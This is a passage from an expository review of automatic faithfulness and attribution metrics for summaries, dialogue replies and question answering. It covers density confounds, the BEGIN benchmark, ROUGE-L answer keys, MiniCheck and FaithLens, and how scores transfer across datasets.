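Durmus and colleagues came closest to the full test, using news summaries. They used human faithfulness ratings of 16 summarization systems, along with two trained metrics, FactCC and DAE. FactCC is a classifier trained on errors that a program inserted into article sentences. DAE checks whether the article entails each grammatical link between words in the summary.

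On individual summaries, DAE's scores had a correlation of 0.38 with human judgments and 0.76 with density. Density correlated with human judgments about as well as DAE did. If density's correlation with them was also 0.38, and DAE matched human judgments only because it followed density, DAE's correlation with them should be about 0.76 × 0.38 = 0.29. The actual figure is higher, so DAE probably detects something besides copying.

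Developers mostly use such metrics to decide which of two systems is better. Durmus and colleagues therefore counted how often each metric ranked a pair of systems as people did. They repeated the count for systems that were both faithful (a human rating above 4.5 out of 5) and abstractive (a density below 30). The last two rows of the table show their metric without and with the remedy described below.

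| Metric | All pairs | Pairs within the abstractive and faithful group |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC, rebuilt on the Electra model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Across all pairs, DAE was no better than density, and within the group both did worse than chance. Durmus and colleagues explain that density stops being useful there because the systems copy to a similar extent. That would explain a fall to about 50%, but density fell to 40.5%, so in most pairs the system that copied more got the lower human rating. DAE and FactCC were wrong about as often as density.

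The size of the fall should be interpreted cautiously. Sixteen systems make only 120 pairs, and the group contains a fraction of them. All its members have ratings between 4.5 and 5, so the human ranking is less certain too, and even a sound metric would do worse when ratings are this close. "Abstractive" is also a loose description, since a density just under 30 means the average word can be in a copied run of nearly 30 words.

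### Training a metric to ignore density

The remedy is a form of adversarial training, in which one part of a model works against another:

1. An encoder, here the language model Electra, turns the article and the summary into a list of numbers.
2. One output uses those numbers to predict whether the summary is faithful.
3. A second output uses the same numbers to predict the summary's density.
4. For each prediction, the training program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would increase the error most. It normally moves the weights the opposite way. It does this for both outputs, so the second one keeps getting better at finding traces of density.
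5. Before the density gradient reaches the encoder, the program reverses its sign. The encoder therefore changes in ways that help the first output and hinder the second.

With θ for the encoder's weights and L for the error of each output, the encoder moves in the direction

−(∂L_faithfulness/∂θ − λ × ∂L_density/∂θ)

The factor λ sets the strength of the reversal and rises gradually from 0 to 1, so the encoder can begin with the main task. If training succeeds, the encoder keeps the information needed to judge faithfulness and discards much of what would reveal density.

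The fairest comparison is with the same Electra model trained without the second output. The remedy raised accuracy from 27.7% to 59.2% within the difficult group, and from 77.9% to 85.3% across all pairs. Reliance on density therefore probably caused many of the original errors. The improvement also shows that the human rankings within the group aren't pure noise. Still, 59.2% is only nine points better than guessing, and the new metric's correlation with density was 0.28, so the encoder had kept some information about density. Durmus and colleagues did not try the remedy on dialogue.

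### Cues that nobody has listed

Adversarial training of this kind works only against a cue that someone has already identified. Finding the cues automatically is impossible in general without extra information, according to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), because two causal explanations can fit the same training data equally well but differ on which feature will remain reliable. The paper also describes a "Whac-a-Mole" effect from earlier research, in which suppressing one shortcut makes a model rely more on another. Durmus and colleagues report how closely their new metric follows density but not how closely it follows other cues, so they could have missed such a shift. The metric's better rankings suggest that it did not just replace density with an equally misleading cue, at least for these 16 systems.

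A later experiment found a less obvious weakness, which training a metric to ignore density would not have removed. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, searched the highest-scoring summaries for common word pairs and built the phrase "the document discusses" from them. They then ended other summaries with either this phrase or a sentence asserting that the summary was accurate. The additions contain no facts from the article, yet they raised the average scores of four trained metrics by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error did. In one hand-picked case, the fact-checking model MiniCheck's score for an unsupported claim about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49. The additions hardly changed the scores from GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted to act as a judge.

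### Is word overlap wholly spurious?

Copying from the source is related to whether a response is supported, unlike the use of a phrase such as "the document discusses". A sentence copied whole is nearly always supported, so a metric should accept it. But a metric that relies on word overlap can also accept near-copies that change a date or drop a "not", and reject good paraphrases.

Joshi and colleagues describe this difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. Replacing "Spielberg" in a film review doesn't make a good review bad, so a director's name scores low on both, and a model should ignore it.

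Word overlap is often necessary for entailment but not sufficient. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the second sentence reduces the overlap and removes the entailment. But "The doctor paid the actor" has the same words as "The actor paid the doctor" and does not follow from the passive sentence. A good metric has to account for both which words match and who paid whom.

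Removing such a feature can therefore reduce accuracy. Joshi and colleagues repeatedly removed information about word overlap from a classifier's internal representation. Once most of it was gone, accuracy dropped sharply on a group of difficult examples. Accuracy barely changed when they removed information about an irrelevant cue, a pair of exclamation marks they had artificially linked to one label.

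The two experiments removed different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the gains from adversarial training. Density mainly reflects the length of copied runs. A model that encodes less information about density may still be able to match individual words, and adversarial training had removed only part of the metric's correlation with density. A sensible aim is to stop a metric from scoring a response as attributable just because it contains long copied runs, while preserving its ability to compare words.

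Word overlap can also help judge qualities other than support. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues, 2024) uses an overlap score that gives more weight to a document's most distinctive words and penalizes long summaries. Across three datasets, its scores correlated at 0.67 to 0.78 with human ratings of how relevant each system's summaries were, compared with 0.63 to 0.88 for a language-model judge.

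### Word overlap in the answer key

Word matching can also mislead researchers who use it to decide which answers are wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examines hallucination detectors for question answering. The models answered from memory without a source, so the study concerns whether answers are correct rather than whether a source supports them. The detectors mostly rely on signs of uncertainty. Semantic entropy, for instance, measures how much several sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning, while eRank and Eigenscore are calculated from the model's internal states.

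To grade a detector, one needs an answer key that says which answers were wrong. Many studies had used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and a reference answer, even with gaps. The score combines precision, the matched share of the answer, with recall, the matched share of the reference:

ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

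Answers scoring below 0.3 counted as hallucinations. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". The model answers with a correct 12-word sentence ending in "1813". Its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/12, which gives a score of 0.15, so it is labeled a hallucination. For a one-word reference, a correct answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1), so any correct answer of six or more words is also labeled a hallucination. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and is not.

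Janiak and colleagues re-evaluated the same detectors, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether answers were correct. The table shows AUROC for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, with no example answers in the prompt. Here AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one.

| Detector | Key based on ROUGE-L | Key based on the judge |
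|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

When responses are labeled using ROUGE-L, the best of these detectors simply counts words and semantic entropy ranks last, but semantic entropy ranks first when the judge's labels are used. The paper reports a 45.9% drop in perplexity's detection score, calculated by dividing the loss by the lower score. As a share of the starting score, the drop is 31%.

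Mistral's long answers are close to a worst case for ROUGE-L. Only 7.8% of them were correct by ROUGE-L, compared with 39.0% by the judge. For Llama-3.1-8B, three of the six published detectors scored higher on average with the judge's key than with ROUGE-L. The researchers compared both keys with human judgments on 200 answers and found agreement of 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. They chose these answers because the two keys conflicted on them, so the figures don't describe agreement on ordinary answers.

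Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain mathematically why a faulty key can favour some detectors. Let p be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and q the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the key's mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, their derivation simplifies to

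measured AUROC − 0.5 = (p + q − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With p and q both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Both scores move towards 0.5, but the better detector still scores higher. The formula does not hold when the key and the detector share a bias. ROUGE-L wrongly marks long answers as incorrect, so a detector that flags long answers scores higher by predicting the key's mistakes. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

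Length remained a fairly good detector even when the judge's labels determined which answers were correct. With five example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral across three datasets. Semantic entropy scored 0.732, and the other five published detectors scored between 0.635 and 0.697. For Llama, variation in length did better than average length, scoring 0.751, behind three published detectors and ahead of the other three. But variation in length scored only 0.610 for Mistral, so someone choosing a length measure in advance could easily have picked a worse one. Santilli and colleagues found that length came last when a language model judged correctness, but they used mostly different models and asked for a single brief sentence, which probably left less variation in length for a detector to use.

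Detectors that use a model's internal states have also performed poorly when responses are based on a source. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 methods, most of which use the model's internal states or its uncertainty. On HaluEval, where the prompt contains both a correct and a false answer, a measure of word similarity with no access to the model reached an AUROC of 0.98. On RAGTruth, which contains a retrieval system's answers labelled by experts, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, none significantly better than chance. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) attributes earlier, better results on RAGTruth largely to a spurious correlation in the data.

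## The BEGIN benchmark: eight metrics tested on dialogue responses

Durmus and colleagues could not complete their test on dialogue because they lacked a set of dialogue replies in which copying and support diverged. Dziri and colleagues came closer in the same year with the final version of BEGIN (Benchmark for Evaluation of Grounded INteraction), a collection of chatbot replies that people labelled for support. BEGIN is used to test metrics rather than chatbots, and a good metric should score attributable replies above unsupported ones, whatever their wording.

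### The responses and their labels

The researchers trained four dialogue models (GPT-2, T5, DoHA and CTRL-DIALOG) on Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, and collected 12,288 responses. Three annotators labelled each response as attributable, unsupported or generic. Their agreement was respectable but imperfect (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.7), so even a perfect metric would disagree with some of the labels. About 70% of the responses were unsupported. CTRL-DIALOG, which was trained with control tags, had the lowest rate of unsupported responses, at 30.8%.

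A year earlier, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) had released a rather different dataset under the same name in *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems*. Later papers report scores on one version or the other, often without specifying which.

| | 2021 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 8,113 | 12,288 |
| Dialogue models | GPT-2, T5 | GPT-2, T5, DoHA, CTRL-DIALOG |
| Training conversations | Wizard of Wikipedia | Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG, TopicalChat |
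| Labels | five | three |
| Annotators per response | one, or three for about 15% | three |
| Krippendorff's alpha | about 0.41 | 0.7 |

The two alphas are not strictly comparable, because the 2021 figure averages several questions that annotators answered on five-point scales. On those scales, if one annotator gives a 4 and another a 5, it counts as a partial disagreement.

These are the five labels of the 2021 version, with their shares of its development set (the tenth of the data that researchers may use for tuning):

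| Label | Share | What the source is about | From the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 33.6% | Elvis Presley's dates and professions | "Elvis Presley was born in 1935, and his death was August 16, 1977" |
| Hallucination | 32.2% | heavier bowling balls topple more pins | "at least ten percent of the ball on two equivalent shots" |
| Generic | 27.5% | the first car races | "That's what makes it such a interesting history to behold" |
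| Off-topic | 6.1% | what a programming language is | "the United States still has the highest population of any country" |
| Contradiction | 0.6% | broccoli is often boiled or steamed | "Broccoli can be eaten raw but not boiled" |

Annotators answered questions about each sentence, such as whether it was on topic and whether the source supported it, and a fixed rule turned the answers into a label. The rule checked for generic and off-topic replies first and stopped as soon as a label applied, so a reply labelled generic could also contain unsupported information. By the researchers' count, 78% of the generic replies may have done so. In the 2022 version, a generic reply conveys no new information, so most of these would presumably now count as unsupported. Moving them would raise the unsupported share of the 2021 data from 39% to about 60%, closing most of the gap with the 70% in the final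 version.

All four models are small systems from 2019 to 2021, and some of their errors, such as the bowling reply's remark about ten percent of a ball, are barely sentences. A current chatbot is more likely to add a plausible detail to an otherwise accurate paraphrase. That kind of error is probably harder to detect, so a metric's score on BEGIN may overstate how well it would work now. A metric that penalizes paraphrase could do even worse on current chatbots if they restate their sources more freely than GPT-2 did.

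### Eight metrics and a synthetic training set

The eight metrics belong to the types described at the start that predate prompted language-model judges: word overlap, embedding similarity, question answering (Q2) and entailment classifiers.

BEGIN's makers left out a training set because a classifier trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another can succeed by learning irrelevant features that both parts share. They instead trained entailment classifiers on MNLI, the general collection of sentence pairs, and on an artificial set of about 8,000 examples that they generated themselves. They call this set adversarial because its examples are meant to be hard. It is unrelated to the adversarial training that Durmus and colleagues used to make a metric ignore density.

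In the 2021 version, each of the five labels accounts for a fifth of the artificial examples, and each has its own recipe:

| Recipe | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Swap subject and object in the source, then have GPT-2 reply | Baking chocolate contains cocoa solids; in the altered source, cocoa solids contain baking chocolate. GPT-2 replies that eating cocoa solids has many benefits. | Hallucination |
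| Replace names in the source, then have GPT-2 reply | The Chihuahua takes its name from a state in Mexico; the altered source has Maine and Rochester instead. GPT-2 replies that "Maine's mayor love them". | Hallucination |
| Negate a human reply | "The skateboarding market is not estimated to be 4.8 billion dollars" | Contradiction |
| Replace an adjective with its opposite | A river in the "north central" part of a state moves to the "south peripheral" part. | Contradiction |
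| Take a reply to another source on the same topic | The source covers the history of Formula One; the reply begins "He is right" and mentions TVs at a race. | Off-topic |
| Have GPT-2 reply with little randomness | "I don't know much about music." | Generic |
| Keep a suitable human reply | The geography "is mostly low lying mountains", as in the source. | Entailment |

To create hallucinations, the researchers altered the source, had GPT-2 respond to the altered text, and paired its response with the original source. Another version of this method replaced up to two verbs. To create contradictions, they altered the human reply itself, after finding that GPT-2's replies were not sensitive to negations or antonyms added to the source. GPT-2 did react when the names in its source changed. These findings are evidence about the dialogue model rather than the metrics.

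The recipes can themselves teach a classifier shortcuts. A human reply qualified as supported only if it avoided first-person pronouns and at least a quarter of its words appeared in the source, so every supported example has some word overlap. A classifier could also learn to reject whatever reads like GPT-2, because GPT-2 wrote all of the generic and hallucinated examples, while people wrote the supported ones. That shortcut would be useless on BEGIN, where a model wrote every response.

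Training on the artificial examples helped a little. On the 2021 development set, with the labels grouped into entailment, contradiction and neutral, T5 classified 69.1% of responses correctly after training on MNLI and 71.0% after further training on the artificial set. On the much larger test set, its accuracy rose from 68.5% to 69.3%. The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%. The classifiers are further behind humans than this gap suggests, because 65.8% of the development responses are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would score only about five points below the best classifier.

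Some of the mistakes seem to come from relying on surface cues. One source reads "Early skiers used one long pole or spear". All three versions of the BERT classifier accepted the reply "they were the first to use a long pole or spear", though the source does not say that anyone was first. In another case, two of the three classified a reply as a contradiction, and the researchers suspect that the word "didn't" caused the error. Individual examples can't establish why a classifier went wrong, which is one reason to look at scores across the whole collection.

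### Copying counts for more than support

In the 2022 study, Dziri and colleagues compared the scores that each metric gave to attributable, unsupported and generic responses. The ranges overlap so heavily that any cut-off misclassifies a substantial number of responses.

The BEGIN paper then separated extractive responses from abstractive ones. Unsupported extractive responses scored higher on average than attributable abstractive ones, as in the earlier New York example, where the near-copy with the wrong date scores higher than the correct paraphrase.

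The finding is easy to overstate. Suppose a metric gives these average scores (the numbers are invented):

| | Extractive | Abstractive |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Unsupported | 0.7 | 0.3 |

An unsupported near-copy scores 0.7 and a sound paraphrase 0.5, the same ranking as in BEGIN. But within each column, attributable responses score 0.2 higher. This metric responds to both copying and support, so it would still be useful to someone who knew how extractive a response was. If both rows read 0.8 and 0.4, the metric would respond to copying alone. Because unsupported extractive responses can outrank attributable abstractive ones even when the metric responds to support, we need to compare scores within a column to tell how bad the problem is.

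Among abstractive responses, most of the metrics did not reliably separate attributable responses from unsupported ones. Q2 did, so at least one of the eight metrics detects something besides copying. This fits Q2's design, since a question can have the same answer in two texts that share few words.

This is better evidence than the correlations Durmus and colleagues found on the 2021 data. Comparing only abstractive responses removes much of the advantage of a metric that tracks density. Some advantage remains because abstractive responses still vary in how much they copy from the source.

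Abstractive text is also difficult for detectors outside dialogue. In *WeCheck*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) sorted summaries, dialogue replies and paraphrases from *TRUE* into ten groups by the share of their words that do not occur in the source. Three detectors, two based on entailment and one on question answering, became markedly less accurate as that share rose. Their own detector, WeCheck, stayed at an AUROC of about 0.85 across the groups. They had trained it first on ordinary entailment sentence pairs and then on real model output, with labels inferred from where other detectors agreed. One of the three detectors that declined was the same model after only the first step. The groups differ in more than abstractiveness, since the most abstractive texts include many one-sentence news summaries, but WeCheck's steady result suggests that better training data can prevent much of the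 loss in accuracy.

### Do longer sources cause the errors?

The metrics also did much worse on the datasets with longer sources. Sources average 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in TopicalChat.

For at least one metric, length does harm by simple arithmetic. Word-overlap F1 combines the share of the response that occurs in the source with the share of the source that occurs in the response. If a 14-word response copies part of an n-word source exactly, and none of its words occurs elsewhere in the source,

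F1 = 2 × 14 / (14 + n)

This gives 0.68 for a source of 27 words, 0.12 for one of 215 words and 0.10 for one of 271 words, although the response is equally well supported each time. A cut-off that works on Wizard of Wikipedia would reject every such response on TopicalChat.

For other metrics, the comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because each average comes from a different dataset. The datasets also differ in their source texts and conversational style, and the models trained on them make different mistakes, any of which could affect a metric's accuracy. A cleaner test would add irrelevant sentences to the sources of the Wizard of Wikipedia responses. The human labels would nearly always stay the same, so a fall in accuracy would have to come from the added text.

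*TRUE* has a similar result with the same weakness. It pools examples from ten datasets and sorts them by source length. The three best detectors became less accurate once the source passed 200 words, although Q2 and the entailment classifier still had an AUROC above 0.825 on sources of more than 500 words. But length again varies with the task, because the long sources are news articles with summaries, while the dialogue sources in this pool average about 25 words.

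A later set of scores neither confirms nor refutes an effect of source length. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested several detectors on the 2022 responses, leaving out the generic ones. Q2 scored 0.56 on Wizard of Wikipedia, 0.73 on CMU-DoG and 0.76 on TopicalChat. It did worst where the sources were shortest, which seems to point the opposite way from the earlier results. But these scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, and a detector that guesses at random gets an area equal to the share of cases it is supposed to find. The labels in CMU-DoG and TopicalChat are heavily skewed, so random guessing alone can produce different scores on the three datasets.

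### Why no classifier exceeded 46%

In the 2022 study, no entailment classifier got a macro-averaged F1 above 46% on the three labels. This is the study's most quoted number and probably its least informative. For a single label, F1 combines precision (the fraction of responses given the label that should have it) with recall (the fraction of responses that should have the label that are given it), using the formula given earlier for ROUGE-L.

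Macro-averaged F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If 70 of 100 responses are unsupported (the share in BEGIN), and, for illustration, 20 are attributable and 10 generic, a program that always answered "unsupported" would have an accuracy of 70%. Its F1 would be 0.82 for that label and 0 for the other two. Its macro-averaged F1 would therefore be only 0.27, which is appropriate because the program ignores two of the three labels.

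The researchers converted the labels of entailment classifiers into BEGIN's labels by treating entailment as attributable, contradiction as unsupported and neutral as generic. This counts some correct answers as errors, because most unsupported responses add to their source rather than contradict it. For example, if the source says that the five boroughs became one city in 1898, and the response adds that the city lies on the Hudson River, the source neither proves nor rules out the addition. An entailment classifier should therefore output "neutral", which is converted to "generic". But the annotators have marked the response as unsupported, so the classifier's correct output is scored as wrong.

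The effect can be very large. In the 2021 data, contradictions made up less than 2% of the responses that were off-topic, hallucinated or contradictory. So let 1 of the 70 unsupported responses contradict its source and the other 69 add something to it, and imagine an entailment classifier that never makes a mistake:

| Label | F1 if "neutral" means generic | F1 if "neutral" means unsupported |
|---|---|---|
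| Attributable | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unsupported | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Generic | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Macro-average | 0.42 | 0.64 |

With the researchers' translation, a flawless classifier would score 0.42 on these 100 responses. This score depends on the invented proportions and would be 0.46 with five contradictions instead of one. Neither translation can give a high score, because the three entailment labels do not match BEGIN's three.

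Two facts limit how much of the poor result this can explain. First, classifiers trained on the artificial set had seen unsupported additions labelled as such, so the translation should have hurt them less. Second, the 2021 study grouped the labels in the natural way, counting hallucinated, off-topic and generic replies all as neutral, yet its best macro-averaged F1 on the test set was only 49.5%. That score was low partly because contradictions were 0.6% of the development data but a third of the score, so a classifier that missed all of them could not have exceeded 67%. The classifiers' accuracy shows that they were mediocre, but the 46% does not measure how well they told supported responses from unsupported ones.

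### Later scores on the two versions

Most later work reduces BEGIN to two labels, which avoids the translation problem but introduces others. *TRUE* used 836 responses from the 2021 development set and counted everything except entailment as unsupported. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, reused the same scores to ask a practical question. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks responses, but anyone who wants to block unsupported ones must choose a cut-off, usually without labelled examples from their own chatbot. Opitz therefore fitted a curve to each detector's scores on the other eight datasets in the comparison:

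p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁ × score)))

Responses with p above 0.5 counted as supported. The last column gives the resulting accuracy on BEGIN. Always answering "unsupported" would give 66% accuracy.

| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy with a cut-off from other data |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.88 | 78.9% |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.86 | not tested |
| BLEURT, trained on human ratings of similarity | 0.86 | 72.5% |
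| BARTScore, based on a language model's probabilities | 0.86 | 72.2% |
| WeCheck | 0.85 | not tested |
| Entailment classifier | 0.83 | 79.1% |
| SummaC, entailment sentence by sentence | 0.82 | 80.3% |
| Q2 | 0.80 | 76.0% |

Similarity and word overlap had higher AUROCs than every method built to check support, including WeCheck, which had the best average across the nine datasets. Metrics that give higher scores to copying do well on this collection because supported replies tend to copy more from the source. Their average word overlap with it is 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the other replies, a gap more than twice as wide as in any of the other ten datasets in *TRUE*.

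Using two labels probably widens the gap. About half of the responses counted as unsupported are generic or off-topic. A remark such as "interesting history to behold" shares few words with any source, so detecting it takes no understanding of the source. Many such remarks would not count as unsupported under the 2022 definitions.

The ranking changes when the cut-off comes from other data. Among the eleven detectors that Opitz compared, SummaC rises from eighth to first and BARTScore falls from fourth to tenth. A score that indicates support in news summaries may mean something else in chat. The new ranking is only partial evidence for the entailment methods, since BERTScore is still within two points of the best.

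Kulkarni and colleagues worked with the 2022 version. They tested FaithDial's critic and a language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, and scored them with weighted F1, which averages the F1 of the labels in proportion to their frequency:

| | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat | Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial's critic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

These numbers look far better than 46%, but weighted F1 penalizes a program less than macro-averaged F1 does for ignoring the rarer label. If 80% of the responses are unsupported, a program that always answers "unsupported" gets 0.71. Kulkarni and colleagues found that a trained consistency checker and a version of BERTScore labeled every response unsupported on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat when each used the cut-off that maximized its score. Both agreed with the labels often enough to look competent, which the paper calls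 a "mirage". The critic also had an advantage on Wizard of Wikipedia because its training data came from edited conversations in that dataset.

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative later scores, based on 436 responses from the 2022 version, half of them attributable. Random guessing would give a macro-averaged F1 of about 50%. GPT-4 reached 77.5%. T5-XXL-TRUE, an entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters, reached 86.4% without further training and 91.5% after training on about 13,000 examples from four other datasets. Entailment classifiers can evidently be much better at telling supported from unsupported responses than the 46% suggested.

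GPT-4 erred almost entirely by accepting responses that were not attributable. It accepted about 39% of these responses and rejected only about 4% of the attributable ones. Some of the wrongly accepted responses may have been generic, because Li and colleagues counted every generic response as not attributable but asked GPT-4 only whether the reference supported the claim. A generic response such as "I don't know much about music" makes no claim about its source, so neither yes nor no is a correct answer.

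## Support checkers and language-model judges on unfamiliar data

T5-XXL-TRUE, the entailment classifier that did well on BEGIN, did much worse on other parts of AttributionBench, which draws on seven datasets and balances each between attributable and unattributable claims. Li and colleagues found that, without further training, the classifier had a macro-averaged F1 of 86.4% on BEGIN and 54.5% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions from specialists. GPT-4's score dropped from 77.5% to between 56% and 60%, not far above guessing.

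A detector can fail on unfamiliar data for reasons other than relying on a surface cue that no longer works. Li and colleagues read 321 mistakes that GPT-3.5 made while writing out its reasoning. In about 66% of them, the model missed a detail or drew the wrong inference. For example, it accepted the claim that a man had become a traitor when the evidence only described a party leader who fell out of favor. Another 26.8% arose because the annotators had seen more than the model had, usually a whole web page instead of an extract. In such cases, even a perfect detector may disagree with the label.

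### Training a checker on missing evidence

One way to stop a checker from relying on surface cues is to train it on examples where the cues don't help. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, had GPT-4 produce such examples. One of their two methods starts with a claim that a person wrote:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
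3. GPT-4 writes a document that covers all of these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version with one sentence left out. If a further check confirms that the remaining material does not establish the fact, this version becomes an example of a document that does not support the claim.

Suppose the claim is "New York's five boroughs became one city in 1898", and a document supports it with two sentences (invented here), "New York's five boroughs became one city in the year the Spanish-American War began" and "The Spanish-American War began in 1898". If the second sentence is missing, the document still contains every word of the claim except "1898", but it no longer supports the claim.

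The other method starts with real documents. GPT-4 summarizes each third of a document in one sentence. The researchers then delete one sentence at a time from that third and check whether the remaining text still supports the summary. Both methods pair each claim with texts that support it and texts that don't. Zhang and colleagues used similar pairs to keep their models from learning the question-type shortcut.

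Tang and colleagues trained MiniCheck on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 difficult ones from ANLI, an existing entailment collection. They tested it on ten datasets using balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on supported claims and accuracy on unsupported ones. The best version of MiniCheck, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7%, and GPT-4 scored 75.3%. The full test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. The same underlying model scored only 61.4% when trained on all of ANLI instead, so the choice of training data made a large difference.

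MiniCheck still responds to some surface features. Ramprasad and Wallace raised its scores by adding empty phrases. They also trained a small classifier to predict human labels from features such as word overlap. All six metrics they tested did worse on summaries where this classifier was confidently wrong, although MiniCheck held up better than the older ones. Errors in the human labels, which are probably more common in these cases, may explain part of the drop.

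Their editing experiments give more direct evidence. When they added a random sentence from the source to a summary that contained an error, most metrics' scores rose at least as much as they did for a real correction. The exceptions were an older question-answering metric and GPT-4o-mini prompted to act as a judge. MiniCheck's scores also tended to fall when a rewording introduced a "not" without changing the meaning.

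### FaithLens and its explanations

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained a larger checker, with 8 billion parameters, that also explains its verdicts. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the reasoning, explanation and verdict for each training example. The researchers then discarded an example if:

- the verdict was wrong,
- the explanation did not make the untrained model more confident of the right verdict, or
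- the example did not help that model on at least half of a varied set of other cases.

This filtering cut the data from 52,000 examples to 28,000. The last stage was reinforcement learning. The checker received one point for a correct verdict, one for the right format, and one if an untrained Llama-3.1-8B reached the correct verdict when given the explanation.

Across 12 datasets, FaithLens had an average macro-averaged F1 of 86.4%, compared with 86.1% for GPT-5.2 and 80.7% for a later 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. Its lowest score on any dataset was 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for GPT-5.2. Without the filtering, its average fell to 81.2%. FaithLens's consistency across datasets is indirect evidence against heavy reliance on one cue, since a cue that works for news summaries is unlikely to work equally well on other kinds of text.

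Better labels probably explain some of the high scores. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the benchmark because earlier researchers had found 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. MiniCheck scored 59.0% on ExpertQA in its original test and 72.9% in Si and colleagues' test, although the model version and the measure had also changed.

An explanation earns the reward by leading another model to the right verdict, which it could do without describing what determined FaithLens's own verdict. A clear explanation therefore does not prove that FaithLens used the evidence mentioned in it.

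### Eight metrics on three tasks

Someone who wants to check a new chatbot needs to know whether a metric that did well elsewhere will also work there. In June 2026, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested this with eight automatic metrics. They kept apart three tasks that researchers often treat as one:

| Task | What the metric has to do | Datasets |
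|---|---|---|
| Finding the passage | rank the passage a sentence came from, or a relevant one, above others | ASQA, MS MARCO, HotpotQA |
| Judging a generated answer | score whether the cited evidence supports a sentence in the answer | four parts of AttributionBench, and HAGRID |
| Checking a short claim | score whether a text supports a short, edited claim | VitaminC |

A metric can match a sentence to the right passage without checking whether the passage supports the sentence's details. For example, a passage about the merger of New York's boroughs is the best match for a sentence that dates the merger to 1898, and also for one that wrongly dates it to 1989.

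To make the right passage harder to find, the researchers took sentences from human-written answers in ASQA and mixed each sentence's own passages with the five passages from other questions that shared the most words with it. Ranking by word overlap placed one of those five above all of the sentence's own passages in 22.5% of cases, while ranking by embedding similarity did so in 6.6%.

An entailment classifier made it in 41.5% of cases, on a smaller sample. Sentences in ASQA often combine several passages, so there may be no single passage that entails the whole sentence. The result therefore does not mean that entailment is a worse test of support. Embedding similarity was the best metric for finding these passages, but it did slightly worse than word overlap at checking short claims in VitaminC (an AUROC of about 0.61 against 0.62).

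### Different winners on different datasets

The next table gives AUROC for five of the eight metrics, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. The two entailment classifiers are named after their training data, MNLI and FEVER.

| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment (MNLI) | Entailment (FEVER) | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA, short claims | 0.634 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.897 | 0.884 |
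| LFQA, long answers | 0.802 | 0.909 | 0.531 | 0.720 | 0.852 |
| Stanford-GenSearch, search-engine answers | 0.818 | 0.838 | 0.822 | 0.765 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA, specialist questions | 0.539 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.608 | 0.577 |
| HAGRID, long answers | 0.752 | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.787 | 0.791 |
| VitaminC, short edited claims | 0.619 | 0.596 | 0.811 | 0.894 | 0.810 |

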